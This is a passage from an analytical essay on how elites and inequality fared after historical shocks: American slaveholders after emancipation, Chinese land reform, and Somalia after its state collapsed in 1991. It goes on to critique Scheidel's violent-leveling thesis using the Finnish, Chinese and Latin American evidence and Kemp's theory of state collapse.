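Among the sons, only the 7 percent deficit is statistically distinguishable from zero. None of the grandsons' small advantages is. Ager, Boustan and Eriksson (2021), in *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock*, accordingly conclude that the sons had almost entirely recovered by 1900 and that the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. (The 2019 draft had gone further and said that the grandsons overtook their counterparts in education and occupation.)

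The sons' result is less certain than the fathers' because the 1900 census did not record wealth. Ager and colleagues instead assigned each son a typical 1870 wealth figure for his occupation and place of residence. A farmer with fifty acres and a farmer with a thousand in the same county would count as equally rich, so the method could miss part of any remaining gap. But when the researchers applied it to the fathers in 1870, it still showed that the larger slaveholders had fallen behind.

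Wrong links between censuses could also exaggerate the recovery, and the risk grows with each generation. If the computer matches a planter with another man's son, that son's wealth need not reflect the planter's losses, and the families will look more alike than they were.

Even taken at face value, the table shows recovery only relative to other well-off Southerners. Southerners, whether or not they were likely to have owned slaves, held at least 50 percent less wealth in 1870 than Northerners who had been equally rich in 1860. The 2019 draft estimates that about a quarter of that loss remained among the sons in 1900 and a tenth among the grandsons in 1940. Ager and colleagues attribute this mainly to the South's weak farming and the growth of Northern industry.

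### How the planters' sons caught up

The sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other former slaveholding families, often ones that had lost less. A father-in-law with money or contacts could help a young man open a store or invest in a cotton mill. The evidence is somewhat indirect, because the researchers could not usually find the wife's parents. They estimated her background from the average wealth of men with a daughter of the same first name, age and state of birth. The published study says only that such connections "may have aided in recovery".

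They think inherited business skill is a less likely explanation. Supervising gangs of slaves was poor preparation for bargaining with tenant farmers. Slaveholders' sons also recovered in towns, where the comparison families had often been merchants or manufacturers who presumably had at least as much business sense. The sons of small and large slaveholders recovered similarly, as did sons in counties that did not specialize in cotton.

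A lottery in Georgia supports the idea that money itself mattered little. In 1832 the state gave away land by drawing names, and the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie found that the winners' sons ended up no richer than the losers'. The effects of an unexpected loss may fade in the same way. But losing money evidently harmed some children of slaveholders in the Cape Colony, in what is now South Africa. A study found that sons there lived shorter lives if their families had received less compensation for the end of slavery.

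Southern planters also used the law. State legislatures passed vagrancy laws that could punish freed people for not having a job, and anti-enticement laws that penalized employers for hiring away one another's workers. Similar laws had largely failed in England after the Black Death, but violence helped Southern employers more, as the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorized Black workers. Planters still had to offer workers more than the cost of keeping a slave, and most gave up gang labor for sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot and gave the landowner part of the crop.

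These laws helped landowners stay above their tenants. They helped larger slaveholders and their equally rich neighbors alike, so they do not explain why the larger slaveholders' sons caught up with the neighbors' sons.

Historians had long disagreed about whether the planters survived as a ruling group. C. Vann Woodward argued in 1951 that the war had ruined them, citing a study of 254 Southern industrialists in which about 80 percent came from families without slaves. But about 79 percent of white households had owned no slaves, so slaveholders' children had lost their advantage in this group but were still represented roughly in proportion to their numbers. Jonathan Wiener later followed more than 200 wealthy planters in western Alabama and found them as likely to stay in the local elite after the war as before it, many of them as merchants who lent to their tenants. Another study found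 more turnover among the richest Southerners than among the richest Northerners during the 1860s. The largest fortunes were probably less secure than planter families' social position in their own counties.

### Families missing from the data

Both studies support the view that a family can lose its property and still pass on an advantage, as Lankina found for educated families in Russia. But their results are not directly comparable, because the Chinese study compares the old elite with everyone else, while the American one compares rich families with other rich families. A 12 percent lead in China and no gap in the South could therefore reflect very different degrees of recovery.

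Both studies omit family lines that died out. If militants killed a Chinese landlord and all his children, his family cannot lower the average income of landlords' grandchildren in 2010. Some landlords' sons never married, because their children would have inherited the label. The Chinese survey also leaves out families that escaped to Taiwan or Hong Kong. The 12 percent figure overstates how well the elite recovered if the survivors who stayed were unusually capable or lucky, but it could be too low if the richest families escaped.

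The American data include only slaveholders who survived the war and could be traced to 1870. Ager and colleagues could link only about 20 percent of men from one census to the next, and those they linked were richer on average. To correct for this, they gave more weight to the kinds of men who were harder to link. They also repeated the analysis without the fathers and sons most likely to have fought, and the results held. Death in battle is therefore unlikely to account for the recovery, though weighting cannot correct for the loss of family lines that ended.

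Both elites also had schools, courts or employers through which they could use the advantages they had kept. Chinese parents could pass on a respect for learning in the 1960s, but it did little for their children's incomes until schools reopened and employers could reward it. In the South, banks failed and credit became scarce, but sons could still inherit land, enforce contracts in court and find work in growing towns. The slaveholders' sons nearly caught up within 35 years, while the Chinese elite's advantage reappeared only in the grandchildren's generation. The landlords had lost their land as well as access to schools and good jobs, and the state had held their children back for decades.

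Forced migration does not always prevent this kind of recovery. Poles forced out of the country's former eastern territories after the Second World War lost their homes and land but were resettled in a country with schools and jobs. Their descendants became better educated than other Poles, perhaps because the families had learned to value what nobody could confiscate. By contrast, the economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues found lasting economic and political decline in the parts of Russia where the Holocaust destroyed whole Jewish communities.

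## Somalia after the state collapsed in 1991

In January 1991 rebels drove the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre out of the capital, Mogadishu. Somalia was left with no working national government, and several attempts to form one failed over the next fifteen years. Russia, by contrast, still had ministries, courts and police after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Unlike Greeks or Romans, Somalis had vaccines, foreign aid and money from relatives abroad to help them through the collapse. Some economists have concluded that most Somalis ended up better off than under Barre.

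"The elite" here means Barre's circle: his relatives, ministers and senior officers, and the businessmen who got land, loans and contracts through them.

### How Barre's circle made its money

Barre seized power in 1969, ending a decade of what New Lines Magazine describes as flawed but relatively open democracy. The economist Peter Leeson describes in *Better off stateless* (2007) how the new government nationalized all land in 1975, along with most large industries. A state title became the only legal claim to land, so officials and their friends could register fields that other people had long farmed. In the south, some of the Gosha minority became serfs on their own land. In the 1980s the country's one bank lent only to state firms and people with political connections.

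Currency rules also favored the circle. Exporters had to sell at least half their foreign earnings to the state at the official rate, which by 1988 overvalued the Somali shilling by more than 120 percent. A trader who sold $100 of goats abroad had to hand over $50 for shillings worth about $23. Anyone with access to dollars at the official rate could buy $50 of imports with about $23 worth of shillings.

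Much of the state's money came from abroad. British and Italian grants covered 31 percent of the budget in each of the first three years after independence in 1960, according to Warsame's *Role of International Aid and Open Trade Policies*. By the mid-1980s aid equaled 58 percent of national income. Little of this money reached ordinary Somalis. At the end of the 1980s the army and administration accounted for about 90 percent of the state's running costs, while economic and social services got less than 1 percent of GDP.

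Barre favored his own clan, the Marehan, and other clans formed armed movements against him. In 1988 his air force bombed the northern city of Hargeisa, and Western governments began to cut their aid. The state depended on that aid and his circle lived off state money, so the cuts probably left him with little to pay soldiers or buy off rivals.

### What became of the circle

Barre retreated to his clan's territory in the southwest and failed to retake Mogadishu. He fled to Kenya in 1992 and died in Nigeria in 1995. His son-in-law, General Mohamed Said Hersi Morgan, became a militia leader and held the port of Kismayo for much of the 1990s. Mohamed Ali Samatar, a former prime minister and defense minister, settled in Virginia, where Somalis who had suffered under the regime sued him. He filed for bankruptcy in 2012, a few months before a judge ordered him to pay $21 million. Another defendant,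 Colonel Yusuf Abdi Ali, had worked as a security guard at an airport near Washington.

Abdiqasim Salad Hassan, Barre's former interior minister, did much better. In 2000, delegates at a peace conference in Djibouti made him president of a new transitional government, though it never controlled much of the country.

The circle probably lost most of its property in Somalia. Militiamen looted ministries, factories and the homes of people who had fled Mogadishu, and members of the winning clans moved into many of the houses. A state title to farmland was worth little without a state to enforce it. Money abroad would have been safer, but no reliable public estimate exists of how much the circle had. Samatar's bankruptcy suggests that some of them had little, although he also had reason to look poor because he was facing a large court judgment.

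### Militia leaders, traders and clan elders

Some of the new leaders had served Barre. Mohamed Farah Aidid, who fought for control of Mogadishu in 1991 and 1992, had been one of his generals and ambassadors. Aidid's main rival, Ali Mahdi Mohamed, was a hotel owner. *Somalia after state collapse* (Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh 2008) cites an anthropologist's finding that the men who overthrew Barre claimed the same kinds of resources that his urban elite had taken in the 1980s. Farmers along the southern rivers, many of them from a Bantu minority that other Somalis look down on, lost land under Barre and again under the militias.

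Traders gained from the end of state controls. At Garissa, a market town in Kenya, annual sales of cattle rose from fewer than 25,000 in 1989 to more than 100,000 in 1998, most of them from southern Somalia. Trade also became more concentrated. The share of livestock traders who sold more than 600 animals a year rose from 20 percent in 1987–88 to 40 percent in 1998. Other businessmen set up telephone companies, airlines and money-transfer firms. They paid militia leaders at ports and roadblocks, but by one account they seldom paid more than 5 percent to the local strongman and 5 percent for security, much less than they had paid the state.

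Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, called *xeer*. If a man killed someone from another clan, elders from both sides agreed on compensation, typically 100 camels for a man and 50 for a woman. His extended family had to pay if he did not, so they had reason to restrain him. In the towns, businessmen also funded Islamic courts that had their own guards. *Xeer* worked worst for people whose clan was too weak to enforce a judgment, such as the farmers along the rivers.

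Hagmann and Hoehne (2009) argue that "state failure" poorly describes a country where so many forms of government emerged. Somaliland, in the northwest, declared independence in May 1991 after a six-week conference. RSIS (2014) reports that local people financed such conferences themselves, while in the south "conflict entrepreneurs" profited from both the fighting and the foreign-funded talks. In *Somalia And Survival In The Shadow Of The Global Economy*, Reno attributes differences in local order partly to how local elites had dealt with the regime before the war and how they had organized the informal economy.

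### Living standards before and after

Leeson compared 18 indicators for the last years of Barre's rule with figures for about 2000 to 2005. He counted 14 as improved, two as worse and one as unchanged, and left income per person undecided.

| Indicator | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 46 | 48.5 |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 152 | 115 |
| Maternal deaths per 100,000 births | 1,600 | 1,100 |
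| People living on less than $1 a day | 60% | 43.2% |
| People with access to a health facility | 28% | 54.8% |
| One-year-olds vaccinated against measles | 30% | 40% |
| People with access to safe water | 29% | 29% |
| Telephones per 1,000 people | 1.9 | 14.9 |
| Adult literacy | 24% | 19.2% |
| School enrollment | 12.9% | 7.5% |
| GDP per person (adjusted for prices) | $836 | $600 |

Kemp's figures, which he gave Wismayer from memory, evidently come from this comparison. He said that maternal mortality fell by 30 percent, "mortality" by 24 percent and extreme poverty by 20 percent. In Leeson's data, maternal mortality fell by 31 percent and infant mortality, rather than overall mortality, fell by 24 percent. Extreme poverty fell by 16.8 percentage points, or 28 percent of its earlier level, so Kemp's 20 percent matches neither figure.

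Kemp also writes that Somalia's improvements "significantly outstripped those of its intact, stable neighbours". Leeson's own comparison is less favorable:

| Improvement, about 1990 to 2005 | Somalia | Djibouti | Ethiopia | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | +5.4% | −15.4% | +9% | −15.6% |
| Infant mortality | +24.4% | +16% | +28.5% | +7.4% |
| Access to safe water | 0 | +1.4% | −4.3% | +35.6% |
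| Access to sanitation | +44.4% | +3.8% | +333% | +7.5% |
| Telephone lines | +1,150% | +40% | no data | +28.6% |

Somalia did better than Kenya and Djibouti on most of these measures, but telephones were the only measure on which it did better than every neighbor with data. Ethiopia did better than Somalia on life expectancy, infant mortality and sanitation. Some neighbors were also unstable. Djibouti had a civil war from 1991 to 1994, and rebels overthrew Ethiopia's government in 1991.

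Powell and colleagues compared Somalia with 41 other countries in sub-Saharan Africa. Between 1990 and 2005, Somalia's rank improved from 37th to 17th for death rate, from 37th to 18th for life expectancy, from 29th to 8th for telephone lines and from 40th to 31st for tuberculosis. Its rank worsened for infant mortality and for two kinds of vaccination. On five of seven measures, Somalia also improved more than the average of five African countries that had wars at about the same time.

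AIDS in other countries could account for much of Somalia's rise in the rankings. In those years AIDS cut life expectancy and spread tuberculosis across much of eastern and southern Africa, but few Somalis had HIV. Apart from telephones, the rankings in which Somalia rose are the ones AIDS would affect most. Tuberculosis became about 20 percent more common in Somalia, and the country's rank improved only because other countries did worse. AIDS elsewhere cannot explain why Somali life expectancy rose by five years, but part of that rise was a recovery from a two-year fall between 1985 and 1990.

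### Problems with the comparison

Somalia had no national statistical office when Leeson made his comparison, and Barre's government had collected few reliable data. Leeson reports that underweight births fell from 16 percent to 0.3 percent. The second figure is far below the rate in any rich country and is almost certainly an error. Powell and colleagues warn that all Somali data need extreme caution. The figures they use put infant mortality at 133 per 1,000 in both 1990 and 2005, probably because nobody had made a new measurement.

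The fall in maternal mortality is also doubtful. In 2015 United Nations agencies revised the 1990 rate to about 1,200 per 100,000 births, which would mean that the rate fell by only about a tenth by 2000. It fell more later, from 1,102 in 2004 to 621 in 2020, according to UNICEF figures on the Global Economy website's *Somalia* page. During that period Somalia again had internationally recognized governments, though weak ones.

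Leeson deliberately left out the worst years. War and drought killed about 300,000 people in the year after the collapse, roughly one Somali in 25, and the later indicators cover only those who survived. Leeson reports a fall in infant mortality, though Powell and colleagues' figures show no fall. If Somalia had about 350,000 births a year, the fall Leeson reports would have saved about 13,000 infants annually, and it would take 23 years at that rate to save as many people as had died.

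Foreign aid could bias the comparison in either direction. Leeson points out that aid was much larger relative to the economy under Barre, so the income figures for those years overstate what Somalis produced themselves. But aid agencies supplied many of the vaccines and clinics that improved health after 1991, so that part of the improvement is not evidence that people do well without any government.

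Remittances raise a similar problem. Somalis abroad sent home between $500 million and $1 billion a year, or $60 to $125 per person for a population of about 8 million. Average income was $226 at market exchange rates. Leeson replies that Barre had eventually outlawed the main channel for remittances, so his fall helped them grow. That is fair, but many of the senders were refugees from the war, and they earned the money in countries with working governments.

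National averages can also hide losses in the areas with the most fighting. *War and famine, peace and light* (Shortland, Christopoulou and Makatsoris, 2013) used satellite images of lights at night to trace city incomes from 1993 to 2009. It found that heavy fighting in the south led to a collapse in light, according to *Economic Activity, International Intervention, and Transitional Governance* (Bonneau and Hall, 2020).

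Bonneau and Hall's own results are more favorable to statelessness. They compared Somalia's nighttime lights with a weighted average of other poor, fragile countries and found that growth stalled after the Transitional Federal Government formed in 2004. They suggest the new government disrupted arrangements that had kept the peace. But politicians set it up in Kenya, and it did not control Mogadishu until early 2007, so its rule can hardly explain a slowdown that began in 2004.

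There is fairly good evidence that life in much of Somalia was no worse around 2003 than in the late 1980s, and probably better in some respects. The evidence is too weak to show how much of the improvement came from the loss of the state.

### The Somalia-Denmark rule

Barre's government had done so little for Somalis that they lost relatively little when it collapsed. Kemp generalizes this into what he calls the Somalia-Denmark rule, which holds that the more a state helps its people and the more they rely on it, the worse the result if it collapses. Leeson similarly limits his own claim, saying that a government with constrained powers might serve Somalis better than none.

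One way to write the rule is

change in welfare = *H* − *S* × (1 − *r*) − *V*

Here *H* is the harm the state stops doing, *S* is the value of the services it stops providing, *r* is the share of those services that someone else replaces, and *V* is the harm done by the violence that follows. Barre's government did great harm and provided few useful services, so *H* was large and *S* was small. By the 1980s Somalis had already built black markets for credit, health care and schooling, and foreign agencies later replaced more of the state's services, so *r* was fairly high. If the Danish state collapsed, Danes would lose pensions, hospitals, courts and a reliable currency, and few of them have practice in doing without these.

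Somali herders fit the rule well. They made up 70 percent of the labor force but received 6 percent of public spending, and most did well after the collapse. School enrollment fits too, because schooling was among the few services the old state had provided, with donors' money. The river farmers fit less well. The state had given them little and taken their land, yet they suffered badly because the militias fought over their fields, so *V* mattered more than *S* for them.

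Outside help can also stop. The famine of 2010–12 killed about 260,000 Somalis. Prospect quotes an Oxfam official who blamed American counter-terrorism sanctions for keeping many aid agencies out of the worst-hit areas.

Denmark has never collapsed in this way, so a proper test needs other countries. Researchers could rank states by how much they provided before they collapsed and by how many people lived on public wages, pensions or rations, then compare the rise in deaths afterwards, allowing for the amount of fighting. If the rule holds, deaths should rise more where people had relied more on the state, and within each country they should rise more among pensioners and city dwellers than among farmers who fed themselves.

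Evidence from Russia gives the rule some support. Male life expectancy there fell by about six years between 1990 and 1994, as the Soviet state, which had employed nearly everyone, broke up, though alcohol played a large part. Libya after 2011 is a poor test because the central bank kept paying salaries, even to rival armed groups, and most workers had been on the public payroll. If the rule holds, people in a rich country whose government fell in an AI catastrophe would lose far more than Somalis did.

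### Leveling or replacement

Somalia is a much clearer case of one elite replacing another than of leveling. Barre's circle lost its offices, its land and its access to cheap dollars, and militia leaders and traders took over much of what was left. The replacement was incomplete, because some of the new leaders had been Barre's officers and ministers.

Nobody has a usable series of Gini coefficients or of the shares held by the richest from before and after 1991. Tatiana Nenova and Tim Harford, whom Powell and colleagues cite, found that Somalia later had a lower Gini than its neighbors, but it may already have been lower under Barre. If extreme poverty fell, the poorest gained, but the owners of the new telephone and money-transfer companies may have gained more.

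## What the cases share and where they differ

Barre's circle in Somalia lost nearly everything it had gained through the state, and Russia's nobles lost as much. Inequality fell steeply in Russia, but nobody can show that it fell in Somalia. The table compares the main cases. "The elite" means whichever group the evidence covers, such as senators in Italy or the richest 1 percent in the world wars.

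| Case | What the elite lost | Inequality | Deaths among the elite | Who took its place | The majority | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek palaces, about 1200 BC | Palaces, offices, tribute | Probably fell | Unknown | Local chiefs | Mixed; population fell by perhaps half over two centuries | About two centuries |
| Senators in Italy, 400–600 | Estates abroad, then at home | Probably fell | Some, in the wars after 535 | Lombards, Byzantine officers, the Church | Taller, but with fewer goods | Perhaps four centuries |
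| Black Death, western Europe | Part of its rents | Fell in most places with records | High, but perhaps half the peasants' rate | Mostly other nobles and merchants | About half died; survivors earned more | From 50 years to three centuries |
| Plague in northern Italy, 1629–30 | Very little | Fell briefly or not at all | Nearly a fifth of Venice's Great Council | Nobody | About a third died; wages stayed flat | About two years in Ivrea |
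| World wars | Foreign assets, bonds, profits | Fell steeply | High among British officers | Managers in Japan; less clear elsewhere | Tens of millions died; many survivors later gained pensions and homes | Until about 1980, longer in Japan and France |
| Russia after 1917 | Nearly all property and legal rights | Fell steeply | High, but uncounted | Communist officials | Millions died; peasants held the estates for about ten years | Until 1991 |
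| Chinese land reform | Land, then access to schools and jobs | Land inequality almost vanished | Hundreds of thousands or more | Communist officials | Peasants gained plots, then lost them to collectives | Grandchildren ahead again by 2010 |
| American South after 1865 | Slaves and much of the value of land | Fell by an uncertain amount | Some, in the war | Nobody, in many counties | Nearly 4 million people gained freedom, then faced coercive laws and violence | Sons nearly level with their peers by 1900 |
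| Somalia after 1991 | Offices, land titles, cheap dollars | Unknown | Unknown | Militia leaders and traders | About 300,000 died; survivors were later no worse off in much of the country | The circle never regained power as a group |

Leveling depended more on whether surviving elites could still collect an income than on how many had died. The families of dead British officers, for example, usually kept their estates.

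The column on the majority rests on the weakest evidence, especially for the ancient cases. The Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025) summarizes a talk in which Kemp blamed this weakness on "the 1% view of history." Palaces and temples kept the records, so the records present the fall of those institutions as a tragedy. He quoted an Egyptian lament, the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, in which servants speak freely and the poor rejoice. The poem is awkward evidence for his argument because it also describes hunger and killing, and scholars still disagree about whether it records real events.

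### Five ways to lose an income

Suppose a rich family owns property worth *K*, which ought to bring in a yearly return *r*. The family manages to collect a share *q* of that return, and the state taxes what it collects at a rate *t*. Each year the family keeps

*K* × *r* × *q* × (1 − *t*)

Each kind of shock acts mainly on one of these terms. When tax and rent collection broke down, as in Mycenaean Greece and the western Roman provinces, *q* fell. Such a breakdown ruins people who rely on officials and written records to collect income from far away. It levels elites only if nobody else takes over the collection, and in Vandal Africa others did take it over.

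Losing armed protection also lowers *q* at first, when tenants stop paying. If the loss of protection lasts, owners lose *K* too, because other people take the land itself. Owners who can arm their own followers may avoid this, as some nobles in southern Gaul did. Whether inequality falls then depends on who takes the land. Russian villagers divided the estates among many households in 1917, while Somali militia leaders kept the best farmland for themselves and their allies.

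Scarce labor reduces *r*. For that to happen, many workers have to die while farms and workshops stay usable. After the Black Death, according to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse*, Europe's total output fell by less than its population, so there was more for each survivor. Employers also have to compete for workers, and the workers have to be free to leave. Mass mobilization helped level incomes in the twentieth century, but Scheidel (2021), in *Beyond technology and wages*, describes how it gave the rich in classical Greece and the Roman Republic a reason to increase inequality. These states called up so many citizens to fight that free labor became expensive, and the rich responded by buying slaves.

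Confiscation takes *K* directly. To level wealth, it needs a new power with enough force to seize property and a reason not to hand it to a few followers. The Norman conquerors of England had the force but wanted the estates for themselves. The communists wanted to abolish private fortunes, and the leveling in Russia lasted about as long as the ban on them.

Wartime taxation raises *t* and requires a strong state. Officials must know what people earn and be able to make them pay, and the government must need a large part of the population to fight. A collapsed state meets none of these conditions. Heavy taxation and a breakdown of collection therefore require nearly opposite conditions, so a country is unlikely to experience both at once.

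Several moderate losses can add up to a very large one. For example, a family with property worth 1,000 that yields 4 percent collects 40 a year and keeps about 37 after an 8 percent tax. If a war destroys or devalues a third of the property, rent controls cut the yield to 3 percent, and the tax rate rises to 50 percent, the family collects 20 and keeps 10. Its after-tax income has fallen by 73 percent, although no single change cut it by more than about half. This helps explain why the world wars hurt the rich so much more than bombing alone could have.

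Payne attributes all these mechanisms to one cause, the growing power of ordinary people. He argues that violence cannot be the essential ingredient, because revolutions in Cuba and Vietnam redistributed property with much less of it than those in Russia and China. Cuba is a reasonable example, but Vietnam is a bad one, since its land reform killed thousands of people and took place during a war. Japan is a harder case for his explanation, because its top income share fell most between 1938 and 1945, under a military government that had dissolved the labor unions.

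Scheidel's later explanation fits the table better. In 2021 he wrote that the effect of a shock to the supply of labor depended "entirely on prevailing power structures", and that state collapse had been the most reliable leveler because it destroyed the arrangements through which elites exploited everyone else. Elites lose when they can no longer protect their income by force, whether their own or the state's. This fits Japan, where the state turned against shareholders, as well as Russia and Rome. But the explanation risks being circular, because unless historians can measure an elite's power before the shock, they may infer that the elite was weak from the fact that it lost.

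### Counting the shocks that did not level

Scheidel arrived at his thesis mainly by looking at large falls in inequality and asking what came before them. He found that nearly all followed a violent shock. How strong this evidence is depends on cases without a large fall in inequality, which this method leaves out.

In one hypothetical history of 1,000 half-centuries across different societies, 200 contain a violent shock and 800 are peaceful. Inequality falls sharply in 40 of the 200 and in only 4 of the 800. Shocks therefore precede 40 of the 44 levelings, or 91 percent. They make leveling forty times as likely, but four in five shocks do not produce it.

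In another version, violence is so common that 900 of the half-centuries contain a shock. Inequality falls in 36 of these and in 4 of the 100 peaceful ones. Shocks again precede nine tenths of all levelings, but they have no effect, because the chance of leveling is 4 percent with or without one. A list of levelings looks almost the same in both versions, so telling them apart requires counting the shocks that didn't reduce inequality and the periods without shocks.

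Scheidel reduces the problem by choosing narrow categories. For example, he counts mass-mobilization wars and leaves out most others, which helps because mass-mobilization wars are rare. With revolutions, this approach risks circularity, since historians call a revolution "transformative" partly because it redistributed property.

Nobody has compiled a full list of cases, but there are partial counts. Schaff's study of 687 conflicts around German towns found that most fighting increased inequality. McCoy and colleagues found that, under less collective governments, house sizes were more unequal in fortified settlements than in unfortified ones. The average Gini was 0.41 in fortified settlements and 0.30 in unfortified ones in Southwest Asia, and 0.27 and 0.20 in southeastern North America. The most unequal fortified sites in Southwest Asia, with Ginis above 0.55, had walls inside the settlement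 as well as around it. McCoy and colleagues think these inner walls protected the richest residents from their neighbors as well as from invaders.

Modern epidemics also usually do not level, and *Epidemics, pandemics and income inequality* gives two reasons to expect them to increase inequality. Lockdowns eliminate more low-skilled jobs than high-skilled ones, because skilled people can more often work from home, and the poor are more likely to have the illnesses that make an infection fatal.

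### Two thousand years of Chinese salaries

A continuous series avoids much of the selection problem because it includes uneventful centuries. In *Long-term wage inequality in imperial China*, Wu, Tong and Zhou (2025) built one that runs from 202 BCE to 1912 CE. Imperial governments paid their officials in grain, silk, silver and servants, so Wu and colleagues converted this pay into the amount of rice it would buy and compared it with peasants' earnings.

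In an article for Asia Times, Zhou describes how the pay gap between officials and peasants changed. Officials under the Han dynasty came to earn about 30 times as much as peasants. War and rebellion narrowed the gap because desperate courts cut officials' pay, but peasants became poorer too. This supports Scheidel, but the fall of the Han around 220 CE, one of the great state collapses of the ancient world, barely interrupted the rise in wage inequality. The gap peaked under the Tang dynasty (618–907) and was lower under later dynasties.

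Zhou attributes much of the later decline to the imperial examinations, which let more men compete for office and so weakened the bargaining power of those who held it. That would be peaceful leveling over several centuries. Scheidel, however, counts the fall of the Tang among his examples of leveling by state collapse, and rebels had killed many of the old aristocrats in the capital. Both explanations could be right, since the state could more easily fill posts by examination once the families that had monopolized them were gone.

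The series covers only salaries, which is a serious limitation for a study of elites because later officials often lived on bribes, informal fees and land. Heshen, a notoriously corrupt eighteenth-century official, reportedly amassed a fortune larger than the empire's yearly revenue. Low salaries under the last dynasty are therefore weak evidence of how rich officials were.

### Hoyer's case for institutions

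Daniel Hoyer, a historian who works with the Seshat databank of past societies, made the selection problem central to his review of Scheidel's book. In the review, *Pulling a Little Optimism Out of a Very Grim Account* (2018), he suggests that the argument would have been stronger with fewer examples and a more systematic test of whether shocks consistently led to leveling and whether societies without shocks consistently stayed unequal.

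Hoyer also points to cases that do not fit. Portugal was neutral in the Second World War and largely sheltered from it, but inequality there fell dramatically. Scheidel writes that the reasons "remain to be explained". Inequality also fell in several Latin American countries in the 1950s and 1960s without a recent shock. Scheidel replies that those falls were short, and that inequality in the region generally rose between 1938 and 1970. Hoyer thinks this dismisses the exceptions without explaining them.

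Hoyer argues instead that a shock weakens the old order, and new institutions then either reduce inequality or fail to. He points to the Black Death, which had opposite results for workers in western and eastern Europe. Scheidel himself attributes the leveling during Ukraine's 1932–33 famine mainly to the forced collectivization that went with it. If institutions are what reduce inequality, Hoyer argues, people might be able to introduce them without the disaster.

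His example of Japan only partly supports his argument. He credits the reforms of the American occupation, but wartime controls had already leveled incomes. Those controls were also institutions, but the government introduced them to fight a war.

Scheidel has moved some way toward this view. In his 2021 essay, he treats technology, law, culture and political power as joint causes and warns against giving any one priority. He still holds that violence was usually what made elites accept new rules, or what removed the elites who would have refused them.

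### Finland, Latin America and the size of peaceful falls

Finland is the strongest challenge to that claim. *Unequal poverty and equal industrialisation* (Bengtsson, Missiaia and colleagues, 2018) estimates Finnish wealth between 1750 and 1900 from 17,279 probate inventories, the lists of property that officials drew up after a death. The richest 1 percent of Finns owned 74 percent of all wealth in 1850 and 50 percent in 1900. The top tenth's share fell from 94 to 87 percent, and the Gini coefficient fell from 0.96 to 0.91.

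Finnish farmers gained on the nobility because they owned most of the forest, unlike farmers in northern Sweden. In 1857 the government lifted a ban on steam-powered sawmills, and exports of timber and later paper grew quickly. Farmers were almost 40 percent poorer than the average Finn in 1850 and 64 percent richer by 1900. Their share of all wealth rose from 13 to 42 percent, while the nobility's fell from 67 to 33 percent.

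On these figures, average wealth in Finland grew about fivefold after adjusting for prices. Nobles' average wealth more than doubled, while farmers' increased about fourteenfold. The old elite lost its dominance without becoming poorer, a combination that appears nowhere in the table.

A fall of 24 percentage points in fifty years is about as large as France's between 1910 and 1950. If the estimate is right, Scheidel's claim that violent levelings have "invariably dwarfed" peaceful ones does not hold, at least for wealth.

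But the estimate depends heavily on poor evidence about the nobles. A fire in Turku in 1827 destroyed many of their records, so Bengtsson and colleagues have good data on them only for around 1850. For 1900, they assumed that Finnish nobles' fortunes had grown at the same rate as those of comparable Swedish nobles. Without the nobility, the top 1 percent's share falls only from 46 to 39 percent, and the Gini hardly changes. Estate tax records for 1914, which do not rely on the Swedish comparison, put the top 1 percent's share at 36 percent. That supports a large fall, though the records are of a different kind.

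Bengtsson and colleagues find no sign that the famine of 1867–68 changed the economy or its institutions enough to reverse the trend. The deaths probably lowered measured inequality a little by reducing the number of landless poor, but they cannot explain why farmers became so much richer.

Ortman and colleagues concluded from ancient house sizes that growth is most reliably equal where institutions stop the gains from going mainly to households that are already the most productive. Widespread forest ownership did this in Finland, because the new industry needed wood from forests that fairly poor people already owned.

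The leveling in Latin America in the 2000s is better documented but less dramatic. Household surveys show that income inequality fell in most of the region's countries. The pay gap between skilled and unskilled workers narrowed, and governments gave more money to the poor. Part of the fall in inequality only reversed the increases of the previous two decades, and the fall slowed after commodity prices dropped around 2014. Surveys also miss many of the rich. In Brazil, tax records suggest that the top 1 percent's share of income barely changed and that the leveling took place mostly among everyone else.

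Scheidel replies that peaceful falls in inequality in such cases were either smaller or the delayed result of earlier violence. The first claim holds for Latin America but is doubtful for Finland. The second works best for Western Europe during the Cold War. He cites research showing that countries closer to the Soviet bloc built more generous welfare states, presumably because their governments feared revolution. But Alfani dates the great modern leveling from 1914 to the mid-1970s, so about half of that period came after the fighting. Iacono adds that labor unions in Denmark, Norway and Sweden grew mostly out of domestic changes in working life and owed little to the war. A longer delay between a war and a fall in inequality gives other causes more time to contribute.

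Violence seems to have been the usual way to bring down an established elite quickly, though it was probably not the only way to reduce an elite's share of wealth. Most violence neither brought down an elite nor reduced its share.

### Kemp's theory that inequality brings states down

Scheidel largely treats violent shocks as events that strike a society and change its level of inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that inequality also causes such shocks. He calls large societies built on domination "Goliaths". In his theory, they arose partly because grain is visible and easy to store, so armed men could seize and tax it. If a few of these men controlled the best weapons and farmers had nowhere else to go, those few could turn wealth into lasting power.

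Power then brought more wealth, and the rich used their power to block reforms that would have cost them money. Ordinary people became poorer and had less reason to defend the state, while members of the elite fought one another for the best positions. A drought or invasion that the society could once have survived now destroyed it. In Kemp's view, rising inequality lay behind every major collapse.

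Some of his evidence about how hierarchies form is persuasive. He notes that the first states arose independently only in the Near East, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes, all regions with storable crops, while farmers of taro and bananas in New Guinea never developed comparable elites. But a good theory of how hierarchies form could still be wrong about how they end.

ZME Science's *Rome's inequality was bad but China's Han dynasty was even worse* reports a study that put inequality at 80 percent of the feasible maximum in Han China, 69 percent in Rome and 89 percent among the Aztecs. The researchers think such inequality might help explain the rebellions that shook the Han after 2 CE, and why some Aztec provinces sided with the Spaniards. But three empires are too few to test this explanation, and the Han dynasty recovered and ruled for almost two more centuries.

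Kemp's largest body of evidence is a dataset of state lifespans. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes a version with more than 440 states, from Egypt's first dynasties to 2021. Kemp and several colleagues used such data to study hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023). They applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate how the risk of death changes with age, and found that a state's risk of ending rose over its first 200 years and then leveled off. Resilience reports that Seshat's data on 291 polities gave a similar result, whereas an earlier study of 42 empires had found the same risk at every age.

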